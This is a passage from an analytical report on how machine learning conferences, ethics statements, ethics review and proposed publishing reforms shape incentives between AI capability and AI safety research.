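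Researchers have interviewed AI safety employers but have not run a hiring study of them. In the last quarter of 2025, the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and it describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. In an earlier round of interviews for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted employers' needs by working style. Safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly wanted "iterators", people who are good at running and refining experiments. Capability research also teaches this skill, so a strong record on capabilities might help someone get a safety job, but a safety record may not be as useful to someone applying for a capability job.

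There is therefore fairly good evidence that universities count conference papers when hiring, but little direct evidence that companies do. There is almost no evidence on whether either prefers capability papers. Counting papers could still favour capability work even if employers have no preference about subject. If a safety project takes 18 months and a capability project takes 12, a student with three years can finish two safety papers or three capability papers, and a committee that counts papers will favour the student with three. The same would happen if conferences accepted safety papers at a lower rate, though the area that includes safety had an average acceptance rate at ICLR 2024.

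Sending out invented job applications wouldn't be a good way to test for a preference for capability candidates. If 20% of capability candidates and 15% of equally good safety candidates got interviews, a study would need about 900 applications of each kind to detect the difference four times out of five. That is more than all the American computer science openings advertised in 2026. A professor could also expose an invented candidate with one search.

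A survey would be cheaper. Researchers could show professors who have served on hiring committees two short CVs, one on capabilities and one on safety, with the same number of papers at the same conferences, and ask whom they would interview. Randomly swapping the subjects between the two CVs would cancel out any other differences. If the true preference were 58% to 42%, a survey of about 300 professors would detect it four times out of five. Asking managers at AI companies the same question would show whether the people who hire most of the field's new researchers have different preferences.

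## What ethics statements and ethics review have changed

A hiring committee can't learn from paper and citation counts what harm the research might do. Since 2020, the main conferences have asked authors to consider possible harms, and they send some papers to specialists for an extra ethics review. These rules could change what authors say, which papers conferences accept, or which projects researchers start. A change in projects would most affect the balance between capability and safety work, but nobody seems to have measured such a change.

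Conference ethics review may be the only place where researchers are asked about the wider effects of their work. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) points out that US rules tell university ethics boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many boards decline to review AI projects that don't directly involve human subjects. A team that develops a surveillance method using existing public data might therefore finish the work before anyone outside the team asks about misuse.

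### From a statement to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering possible societal consequences, "both positive and negative". According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers wanted researchers to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products. The statement didn't count toward the page limit, and researchers with theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no societal consequences.

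The organisers told reviewers to check the statement but promised not to reject a paper solely because of it. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the organisers also warned in the call for papers that papers could be rejected on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible, since a paper can have an unethical dataset and a good statement, but authors could easily have been confused about how much the statement mattered. About 9% of submissions omitted the statement, though accepted papers had to include one in the final version.

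NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) reports that the 2021 chairs consulted authors, who wanted more guidance and flexibility. The chairs replaced the statement with a checklist on responsible research, which included a question on whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. NeurIPS also published ethics guidelines (NeurIPS, 2021) and later adopted a formal Code of Ethics (NeurIPS, 2023).

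When the NeurIPS checklist asked only about negative impacts, authors had less reason to fill the discussion with benefits. But the discussion now counted toward the page limit. NeurIPS added a page to compensate, which authors could use for another experiment instead. The checklist now asks about both positive and negative impacts again.

### What authors must do in 2026

The table gives the current rules. The ICLR column is for its 2027 conference, whose submission deadline was in September 2026.

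| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Complete the checklist | Include an impact statement | Read, follow and acknowledge the Code of Ethics |
| Optional | A section on broader impacts | Anything beyond two stock sentences | An ethics statement |
| Effect on page limit | Counts if it is in the main text | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, but may not exceed one page |

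If a paper has no checklist, NeurIPS rejects it before review. Under its instructions, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reproduces, answering "No" or "NA" is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors justify each answer in one or two sentences.

ICML still requires a statement, but it supplies one that authors may copy word for word. The stock version says the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML considers this enough when the consequences are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". It still encourages authors to consider saying more, because ethics reviewers will see the statement if somebody flags the paper.

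ICLR requires a statement on the use of AI tools but only recommends an ethics statement, and it tells authors who know of no ethical issue that they don't need one. A paper can therefore leave out how other people could misuse its method.

The student with a cheaper way to train language models could probably satisfy the rules at any of the three conferences without naming any possible harm.

### How a paper gets an ethics review

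At NeurIPS, reviewers and area chairs flag papers that may violate the Code of Ethics. The 2026 review form has boxes for eight kinds of major concern, including data privacy, discrimination, environmental impact, and safety and security. Reviewers are supposed to flag a paper only if the concern, if true, would justify rejection, and they may not also lower their score before the ethics review.

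If the problem is obvious, the reviewer can skip the ethics review and go straight to the area chair. NeurIPS gives the example of a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal. Its other example is a paper that fails to discuss dual use, meaning harmful uses of a method that also has good ones. The committee can ask the authors to revise such a paper or reject it. Answering "No" on the checklist is therefore slightly riskier than the instructions suggest.

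Volunteers do the ethics reviews. On 12 May, NeurIPS (2026) invited people to nominate themselves to review up to five papers each, mainly between 6 and 20 July. NeurIPS reported that reviewers flagged 502 papers in 2023, or 3.77% of submissions, down from 4.37% the year before. At the 2023 rate, reviewers would flag about 1,160 papers at NeurIPS 2026. With a limit of five papers per volunteer, even one ethics review for each flagged paper would require more than 230 volunteers.

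At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers suggest ways to reduce a paper's risks. The regular program committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the code of ethics, though NeurIPS describes this as rare. In past cases, authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to resubmit. ICML has a similar arrangement, and its program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

Whether a paper gets an ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. In the 2021 experiment with two committees, a paper that one committee flagged had about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. That is higher than the roughly 2.5% expected by chance, but an author whose paper had a real ethical problem could still reasonably expect it to escape notice. Reviewers also flag papers that turn out to have no ethical issue. NeurIPS called these flags false positives in its account of the 2022 process.

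### What authors wrote in 2020

The effect on what authors write is the easiest to study, because NeurIPS published a statement with every paper it accepted in 2020. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest was just "Not applicable". The researchers counted 185 statements (10%) as opting out, but 74 cases were ambiguous, so the share could be anywhere from 7% to 11%.

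Authors opted out in a quarter of theory papers and 24% of papers on optimisation, which includes methods for training models, but in only 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Still, three quarters of theory papers included a statement, even though NeurIPS had told theory authors they didn't need to write one.

Ashurst and colleagues counted related words in the statements to check whether authors wrote more about positives than negatives. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by about two to one. The researchers call this a crude measure, partly because an author can imply a benefit without using any of the listed words, for instance by mentioning healthcare.

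Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped the consequences that authors described.

| Subject | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalisability | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |
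| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Authors wrote about efficiency more than any other subject, usually as a benefit and often as a purely technical one. Many evidently used the statement to repeat the kind of gain they had already reported in their results. Others ended with a caveat that would fit almost any paper. One group wrote that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses and that their work was "no exception."

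Even so, the requirement almost certainly made authors say more about harm. Almost none of the earlier highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned potential harm, while 80% of the 2020 statements contained at least one word related to "negative". The samples and methods differ, and some of those words may have been technical terms or used to deny harm, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it.

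Authors were less willing to say who should prevent the harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 24% of the statements gave some indication of who was responsible for acting on a recommendation, such as engineers, companies, policymakers or other researchers. Another 7% made recommendations without assigning responsibility. After NeurIPS made the statement optional, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues returned to this subject in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), coding ethics reviews as well as statements.

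Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they wrote their statements. The online survey received 50 responses, 37 from people who had submitted to NeurIPS. Most authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three quarters believed the conference ignored the statements completely, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

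Some respondents valued having to think about consequences, while others resented it. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." People with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, so the percentages are rough. But 92% said that examples would have helped, which suggests that some of the poor statements came from inexperience rather than indifference.

### Stock answers

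Another respondent expected the statements to "become pro forma with time", since authors could borrow from earlier papers. ICML now provides stock sentences that authors can use. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many do, although searching the accepted papers for the exact words would take an afternoon. The count would be easy to misread, because a theorist who copies the sentences may have thought carefully and found nothing to add.

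The closest recent evidence concerns disclosures of AI tool use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) analysed 12,577 disclosures by ICLR authors and found that 64% of submitted papers included one, even though nobody strictly enforced the disclosure rule. It also found several disclosures with duplicate wording. Ethics statements probably have the same problem, although people may copy an account of their own writing habits more readily than a discussion of harm.

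Some answers on the NeurIPS checklist are candid but not very useful. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do machine learning engineering on their own, answers "No" to the question about societal impacts, explaining that it discusses benefits but does not discuss risks, such as unsafe changes to models, as concretely. Readers learn that the authors know of these risks, which is more than many papers offered before 2020, but the authors didn't have to examine them.

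*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A" to the question about societal impact. The justification given is that the work could speed up the development of neural networks and so "shares the many risks of advancing AI", none of them specific to this paper. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact. The answer therefore contradicts its justification, but the choice is understandable, since the same justification could apply to thousands of other papers.

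### Effects on acceptance

In 2020, the NeurIPS chairs sent ethics advisers 13 papers that reviewers had flagged but rated highly on technical grounds. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. According to the chairs' account, quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), some of the seven needed a clearer discussion of risks and others had to remove problematic datasets. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted a few conditionally.

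The risk of rejection on ethical grounds was low enough to explain why authors put so little time into their statements. In 2020 the conference accepted about 1,900 papers and rejected four for ethical reasons, so the risk to an otherwise acceptable paper was about 0.2%. If an author valued an acceptance as much as 500 hours of work, removing that risk completely would be worth about one hour, and just under half of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents spent less than that. Authors with sensitive data faced a higher risk and had more reason to be careful.

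Counting rejections probably understates the effect of ethics review. Reviewers can give a paper a low score for an unaddressed ethical problem without flagging the problem, and authors may fix a dataset before submission because they expect objections. Measuring this would require comparing similar papers under different rules, which nobody appears to have done. Even so, the remedies the 2020 chairs describe wouldn't have stopped anyone from publishing a more capable system.

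### Effects on which projects researchers start

Impact statements could be useful even if no paper is rejected because of them. Supporters hope that authors who expect to write about harm will think about it while they can still change the project. Writing a statement for every paper could make this a habit, and publishing the statements shows others which dangers researchers in a field recognise and which they overlook.

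The main problem with ethics statements is their timing. Most 2020 statements described consequences in retrospect, so Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that authors wrote them near the end of the project. This was partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was already well advanced. Authors in 2026 know about the requirement in advance, but they still fill in the forms at submission, after months of research. Few will abandon a finished paper because of what they write there.

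Researchers can also write a good statement about work they intend to continue. The longest statement in 2020, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some co-authors had worked mainly on these questions. The paper won a best paper award, and OpenAI went on to build more powerful models. The statement may well have improved how OpenAI released them, but it seems unlikely to have slowed capability work.

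In 2021 it was too early to tell whether ethics statements had changed anyone's research agenda. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested interviewing authors and checking whether concerns from one year's statements appeared in the next year's research. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar and colleagues, 2022) also called for more research on ethics review measures and more coordination between conferences.

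Growth in safety research since 2020 can't show whether ethics statements changed what researchers work on, because ChatGPT and new funding arrived in the same period. A randomised trial could test this. Several months before the deadline, a conference could ask a random half of its past authors to write half a page on the possible consequences of their next project, then compare what the two halves submit. If the exercise raised the share who submit a safety paper from 8% to 10%, a trial with about 3,200 researchers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NeurIPS could recruit enough people from among its own reviewers.

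### Catastrophic risk

The rules are much more specific about bias and privacy than about catastrophe. The NeurIPS code covers surveillance, consent, fair pay for research subjects and discrimination in services such as healthcare and credit. Under safety, authors are asked to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse, which could include help with building a biological weapon. But the code doesn't mention losing control of an AI system or the possible dangers of faster progress in general.

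ICML's *Research Ethics* goes further in limiting what authors have to consider. Risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways" may fall outside a paper's scope, and authors needn't address them comprehensively. This exemption is sensible for a theorem about convergence, but it also excuses most of the work that worries researchers like Hendrycks and Mazeika, since better training methods are highly general-purpose and many reviewers consider catastrophic risk speculative.

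The statements from 2020 reflect the same priorities. Ashurst and colleagues counted "privacy" 403 times and "bias", "biases" and "fairness" 884 times combined, compared with 202 for "safety". Neither catastrophe nor loss of control was among the main subjects that Nanayakkara and colleagues identified. Authors who discussed safety often meant the reliability of systems such as self-driving cars. Language models have since become far more capable, so authors might write more about extreme risks today, but the stock answers make it easy to avoid the subject.

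The rules may even take up more of safety researchers' time than of capability researchers' time. NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and ICLR lists "potentially harmful insights" among the topics for an ethics statement. A team that finds a way around a chatbot's safety training therefore has to deal with the company and explain its decision to publish, while a team that makes training 20% cheaper can meet the requirement by copying two sentences. The extra care is justified when publication could cause immediate harm, but competing capability papers don't require it.

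## Which reforms have been proposed, and what they would change

Ethics rules have left the rewards for research largely unchanged. Other proposed reforms would change those rewards more directly, by widening what conferences accept, rewarding good reviewers, limiting submissions or giving researchers somewhere else to publish. Most proponents of these reforms want better peer review in general and say little about safety. How each reform would affect the balance between capability and safety work depends on which of the two suffers more from the problem it addresses.

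### New kinds of contribution

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types. NeurIPS (2026) expected most papers to fall under the general type. The other four are theory, use-inspired (methods designed around a specific real-world need), concept and feasibility (bold ideas that no single paper could fully test), and negative results.

Three of the types could help safety research. Reviewers shouldn't penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, and they may treat a new mathematical framework or definition as significant in itself. This suits agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems. A concept paper can support its claims partly with conceptual arguments, which conferences otherwise rarely reward. A negative-results paper doesn't have to offer a remedy, so a researcher who finds that a popular safety method fails could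 report that finding alone.

NeurIPS sets a high bar for significance and originality in concept papers and negative results. A concept paper needs the potential to change how people solve an important class of problems. A negative result has to contradict a popular belief and matter to many people. Under the guidelines, a negative result about something "few people would need or want" is not significant. A reviewer who considers deceptive AI a remote worry could cite that guideline against a paper showing that a monitoring method misses deception. The requirement to contradict a popular belief could also count against useful warnings. If reviewers already expect new jailbreak defences to fail, a paper showing that one does will struggle to qualify.

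NeurIPS has a good reason for the high bar, since without it authors could relabel any failed or unfinished project as a concept paper. But authors choose the paper type most likely to be accepted. If a paper with a promising safety idea has a 15% chance of acceptance as a concept paper and a 20% chance as a general paper with a benchmark result added, its authors will add the benchmark, just as they would have without the new type.

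NeurIPS illustrates its main-track paper types with ten well-known papers. The two concept papers introduced general methods: a new kind of neural network and a way to fit statistical models to large datasets. Of the other examples, one is about robustness and another about fairness, but none is about AI systems that mislead people or escape control. NeurIPS provides the examples to help authors choose a type, so they aren't evidence of what it values, but they give reviewers little help in imagining what a good conceptual safety paper would look like.

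NeurIPS sent authors its decisions in September 2026 but doesn't seem to have published acceptance rates by paper type. Those rates would be hard to interpret because authors chose their own types. A more informative test would be to send the same concept papers to two committees and tell one to treat them as general submissions. NeurIPS has sent the same papers to two committees before, in 2014 and 2021.

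### Evaluation and position papers

Researchers who build tests instead of methods can submit to the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track. It has its own review form but follows the main track's timeline and overall process, according to its reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS also considers a largely theoretical paper defining a new measure of fairness to be within the track's scope, along with a recent paper on how tests exaggerate the readiness of medical AI. A safety researcher who devises a good measure of honesty could therefore publish it there without also making a model more honest.

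If a lack of benchmark scores holds safety research back, this track should help a lot. But safety already has about 210 benchmarks, many of which measure danger poorly or mostly measure general capability, and rewarding people for making more could add to the problem. Reviewers could reduce it by asking how closely each new safety benchmark correlates with general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend. The track also accepts capability benchmarks, which would draw researchers toward capability work.

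A position paper is the most obvious format for work that nobody can score. According to the call for papers (NeurIPS, 2026), position papers argue for a view about what should be done. They can use a wider range of methods and have to meet different criteria for significance. The focus on what should be done suits a proposal to regulate AI better than it suits some conceptual safety research. For example, a paper on what goals an advanced system would develop makes a claim about what is true, so it might need an added recommendation to be eligible.

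The track was also very hard to get into at first. NeurIPS (2025) reports that its pilot received nearly 700 submissions, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and initial checks. It accepted 40, or about 8%, compared with 24.5% in the main track. The organisers wanted to give each accepted paper more attention, and they rejected some papers with high scores. Authors complained that this made the track exclusive and limited the range of views. The low rate made position papers a risky choice for a student who needed a publication, but it is not evidence of how the track treated safety.

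NeurIPS (2026) then promised acceptance rates for position papers closer to those of its other tracks. It also brought back discussion between authors and reviewers, and drew reviewers from a shared pool because many people had perceived a bias against technical topics. At the main track's 2025 acceptance rate, about 240 of the 969 position papers submitted in 2026 would be accepted. That number is feasible, since ICML accepted 743 position papers the same year.

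Machine-written papers may be a harder problem. The position track required people to write their own papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. In a post on AI-generated papers (NeurIPS (2026)), the track chairs say they checked submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector. They desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule. In the chairs' first test, Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text in 42.7% of position papers, compared with 9.3% of a sample from the evaluations track. The chairs based their final decisions on a stricter test with a lower risk of false accusations.

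A detector can only identify a style of writing, so the figures don't show how many papers had worthless arguments. They suggest, though, that a track for arguments attracts more machine-written text than one for evaluations. Reviewers of conceptual papers have no experiment to rerun, and checking whether a fluent argument is sound can take longer than generating it did. Any reform that makes room for conceptual safety work will have this problem.

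### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques of published work. They think better reviewing can't prevent most errors, because reviewers have only a few weeks and finding a deep flaw often takes longer. Once a flawed paper has been accepted, the large conferences have no editorial board that can remove it, and authors rarely withdraw their papers.

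One of their examples is *Privacy for Free*, an outstanding paper at ICML 2022, which claimed that a way of condensing training data also protected the privacy of the people in it. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result. A company that relied on the paper could have exposed its users' data.

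Critics would submit papers to the proposed track for full peer review, and the authors they criticise could take part. Schaeffer and colleagues would probably start with a pilot. The main difficulty is that both sides have an interest in the outcome. Critics may target rivals, and the original authors have reason to want a refutation rejected. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that some of their case depends on anecdotes.

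The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched in 2018, is the closest thing to a trial of these reforms. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the challenge would become an official track at the 2026 conference. Authors must first have a paper accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. A careful study that fails to reproduce a result counts as much as one that succeeds. The organisers say they had to create a route to publication and recognition because reproducibility studies don't score well on novelty, the field's usual standard.

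This track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues want, because a result can be reproducible and still mislead people. For example, several papers predicted that AI models would rapidly deteriorate if they trained on earlier models' output. This happened when each model trained only on its predecessor's output. When researchers mixed in real data, as developers would, the models deteriorated little or not at all. The new track accepts studies that test a result in new settings, so it might have accepted a paper making this criticism.

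AI agents have made checking papers much easier. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from ICML 2026 in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23% (about 510 papers). Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so many of these apparent refutations could be wrong. A refutations track might soon receive more candidates than people can check.

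Even so, such a track would probably help safety more than capabilities. If a faster training method doesn't work, other researchers find out when they try to use it, but a defence that doesn't work can look fine until somebody attacks it. Safety research therefore depends more on people who deliberately look for faults, and they currently get little credit.

### A risk statement for papers

Unlike the reforms discussed so far, Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal concerns the topic of research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* includes a template for a statement that authors could attach to a paper, explaining how the work would reduce existential risk and whether it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.

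The second question is the important one because it isn't on the conferences' own forms. A team with a new way to detect deception would have to consider whether the method also makes models more useful. The student with a cheaper training method would have to either leave the question blank or admit that the work mainly advances capabilities.

Authors would be judging their own work, though, and experience with broader impact statements suggests that many would give stock answers. If the statement were voluntary, mostly safety researchers would fill it in, which would add to their work without affecting capability researchers. No conference seems to have adopted it. A statement based on measurements would be harder to fake. Authors could report how much a method changed a model's safety and general capability scores, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for anomaly detection.

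By itself, the statement would mainly expose safetywashing. It would change what researchers work on only if reviewers gave credit for the answers. Under the model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS scores, a bonus of 0.3 points out of ten would raise a typical group's acceptance rate from 23% to about 30%. Such a large reward for one good answer would lead authors in every subfield to look for ways to claim it.

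### Rewards for reviewers

Other reforms would keep the criteria but encourage reviewers to apply them more carefully. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, propose showing authors each review in two stages. Authors first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions, and rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions are constructive. They see the weaknesses and the score only after giving this rating, so they can't mark a reviewer down for being harsh.

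Reviewers with good ratings would earn digital badges to display on their academic profiles. Persistently bad ratings could limit a reviewer's right to submit papers. Kim, Lee and Lee support the idea of badges with a study in higher education, in which students who could earn them took part more and wrote richer comments. This is only indirect evidence that badges might get busy professors to check proofs.

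They expect some reviewers to pad the list of strengths to please authors, and suggest a length limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies a bigger problem. Because authors would rate only the first half of the review, while the decision depends mostly on the second, reviewers who want a badge would have a reason to move effort from judging the paper's flaws to summarising it well.

*Want Better ML Reviews?* proposes a currency called OpenReview Points, after the website that most of these conferences use. A reviewer might earn 1 point for a standard review, 2 for an emergency review and 3 more for being outstanding. Points would buy privileges at any participating conference:

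| Privilege | Suggested price |
|---|---|
| Skip an assigned review duty | 5 points |
| Excuse a co-author from reviewing | 10 points |
| Get an extra expert reviewer for a borderline paper | 50 points |
| Free registration | 100 points |

The extra expert could matter a good deal for safety. Kim, Lee and Lee found that on average 17% of the top 20 research keywords at a major AI conference change each year, so reviewers often have to judge topics they don't know. An author whose paper on deceptive models went to three specialists in image recognition could pay for a better-informed opinion. But someone who writes four standard reviews at each of three conferences a year earns 12 points a year, and would need more than four years to afford one. Researchers in older subfields would have the most points, while the newcomers who need experts most would have few. (The prices are only examples,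 and a conference could lower this one.)

So far, conferences have relied more on punishment. CVPR 2025 desk-rejected 19 papers whose authors had been highly irresponsible reviewers. ICML 2026 desk-rejected about 2% of submissions over reviews that broke its ban on language models. *Want Better ML Reviews?* argues that rejection is too harsh a penalty for more common faults, such as asking for "more experiments" without saying why. A shared currency would need several conferences to agree on it. Program chairs from five conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are scheduled to discuss how to redesign their conferences at AI-Native Academia (2026), a NeurIPS workshop on 12 and 13 December.

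Neither proposal favours any topic. If reviewers became more careful, work that is hard to check would benefit, whether conceptual safety research or an untested idea for a new kind of network. Awarding the same number of points for every review could have the opposite effect, because relying on proxies would be the quickest way to earn them. In Liu and colleagues' game, a community that relies on proxies keeps doing so unless the extra reward for careful work is large enough. The 3 points for an outstanding review would therefore matter more than the 1 point for an ordinary one, and conferences would need a good way to recognise outstanding reviews.

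### Limits on submissions

ICLR introduced two submission limits for its 2027 conference. A person may be an author on at most 20 submissions, and on at most one that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer is roughly someone who has published at a major AI conference. The organisers want to save reviewers' attention for work that is likely to matter and to encourage authors to submit fewer, better papers.

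Their data support the second limit better than the first. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate for papers by program committee members. A quarter would be about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported for the whole conference, so the two counts must cover different sets of submissions. About 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors came from people who had submitted several such papers. The new rule would have removed about 4% of all submissions if each of those people had submitted two, and nearly 8% if each had submitted many.

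The 20-paper limit affects hardly anyone, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. ICLR says that 20 is more than anyone could reasonably contribute to. *Want Better ML Reviews?* suggests that such caps mostly change who appears on the author list. At ICLR 2025 the most prolific author was on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author on more than 7. A professor over the limit can take their name off a few papers, and their students can still submit them. ICLR also admits that its rule for new authors gives experienced researchers a chance to sell or trade authorship. If ICLR 2027 receives more than 60,000 submissions, as looks likely, the limits can't have done much to contain the total.

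A tighter limit on submissions could improve the incentives. The hypothetical researcher could expect more acceptances from three quick papers than from one careful one. Under a limit of one submission, the careful paper would be the better choice, because it is twice as likely to be accepted as a quick one. This would help any research that takes a long time, which may include much of safety research. But someone with only one submission might also choose their most conventional project to reduce the risk of rejection.

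One paper per ICLR is probably enough for most independent safety researchers, though some people worry that limits will hurt them most because they often work without a university or an experienced co-author. Only about 15% of the papers without a qualified reviewer had a single author, and a researcher on a mentoring programme such as MATS can usually add a published mentor as a co-author. The rule is more awkward for people from other disciplines. For example, two security experts who have published only at security conferences could submit just one of their papers on attacking language models. ICLR says that established interdisciplinary researchers may lose out, as may junior researchers with a backlog of good papers.

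arXiv, the website where most machine learning researchers post their papers, began limiting submissions on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had grown from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 two years later, and the latest month's papers produced almost 9,000 requests for support. Each person may now submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once.

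The limit of two papers a month applies to the person who submits them. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Someone working alone can't do that, and Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected submissions count toward the limit. Avasthi mainly objects that arXiv is tying the pace of science to its volunteer moderators' time just when AI tools let people work faster. But the limit still allows up to 24 papers a year, about five times what the average AI professor publishes. It would hold back an independent safety researcher only if they were using AI to produce papers faster than most readers could keep up with.

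An earlier arXiv rule probably affects safety research more. The Decoder reported that arXiv now requires computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere before it will accept them. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology. The safety researcher Stephen Casper, quoted by MEXC, objected that the people who write review and position papers are disproportionately young, short of computing power, or at institutions with little publishing experience. An independent researcher with a new argument about AI risk may therefore need a conference to accept it first, and the NeurIPS position track accepted only 8% of submissions in its first year. The researcher can still post the argument on a forum, but a university that counts conference papers will give no credit for it.

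### A journal for alignment

A group of alignment researchers set out in 2026 to found the Alignment Journal rather than try to change the conferences. The journal is meant for work that needs more scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it doesn't raise a score on a popular benchmark. It will start with foundational research, including theories of agency, proofs about safety, scalable oversight and the theory behind interpretability. Its advisers include Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

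The journal plans to pay its reviewers and publish their names. Reviewers will write a guide to each accepted paper, explaining who should read the paper, what it contributes and what its weaknesses are. This would give a hiring committee more information than acceptance alone. The editors also hope to publish papers about a month after submission, compared with twenty weeks from deadline to decision at NeurIPS. Philanthropists are paying for the first year.

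This is the only one of these reforms designed for the work most disadvantaged by preferences for capabilities and for measurable results. But the editors are wary of speculative philosophy, because it requires editors who can judge it and could hurt a new journal by making it seem less rigorous. They also don't plan to accept replications at first.

The journal's main weakness is that publishing in it may not help anyone get a job. CSRankings counts only selected conferences, and a hiring committee that doesn't know the journal can't tell how selective it is. Researchers with secure posts can publish there anyway, but a doctoral student might reasonably try ICLR first and send the journal what ICLR rejects, which would make it harder for the journal to build a reputation.

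### Whether separate venues isolate safety research

If safety researchers had their own journal and conferences, they might talk only to one another. The people who build capable systems would see fewer safety papers, and students would come across the subject less often.

Ethics research is a useful comparison because it already has its own conference, FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency. FAccT evidently didn't draw all ethics papers away from the main conferences. In Silva's count, ethics kept a steady share of papers there while the conferences grew several-fold, so the number of ethics papers rose too. But safety, which has no venue of comparable standing, grew from a tiny share to about the same share as ethics. FAccT may have absorbed papers that would otherwise have gone to NeurIPS, or ChatGPT may have boosted safety research more than ethics research.

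Ethics researchers don't seem especially closed off either. In Roytburg and Miller's count, they were slightly more likely than safety researchers to work with the other group. But the count covers only ties between those two groups. Ties with capability researchers matter most here, and nobody seems to have measured those.

There is better reason to think that publishing in a smaller venue reduces a paper's readership. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model). The critique appeared in *Distill*, a respected online journal, and has 2% as many citations as the original paper. Critiques usually get less attention than the papers they criticise, so the gap can't be due entirely to the venue. The reproducibility challenge also spent years in satellite workshops and journals before moving into NeurIPS, and its organisers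 say each step increased the incentive to take part.

A separate conference could also weaken the review of safety papers at the main ones, because conferences recruit reviewers largely from their authors. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. If a third had gone elsewhere, safety's share of accepted papers would have fallen from 8.3% to 5.7%, and many of the authors best able to review the remaining safety papers might have left too. Those papers would then go more often to reviewers who don't know the subject.

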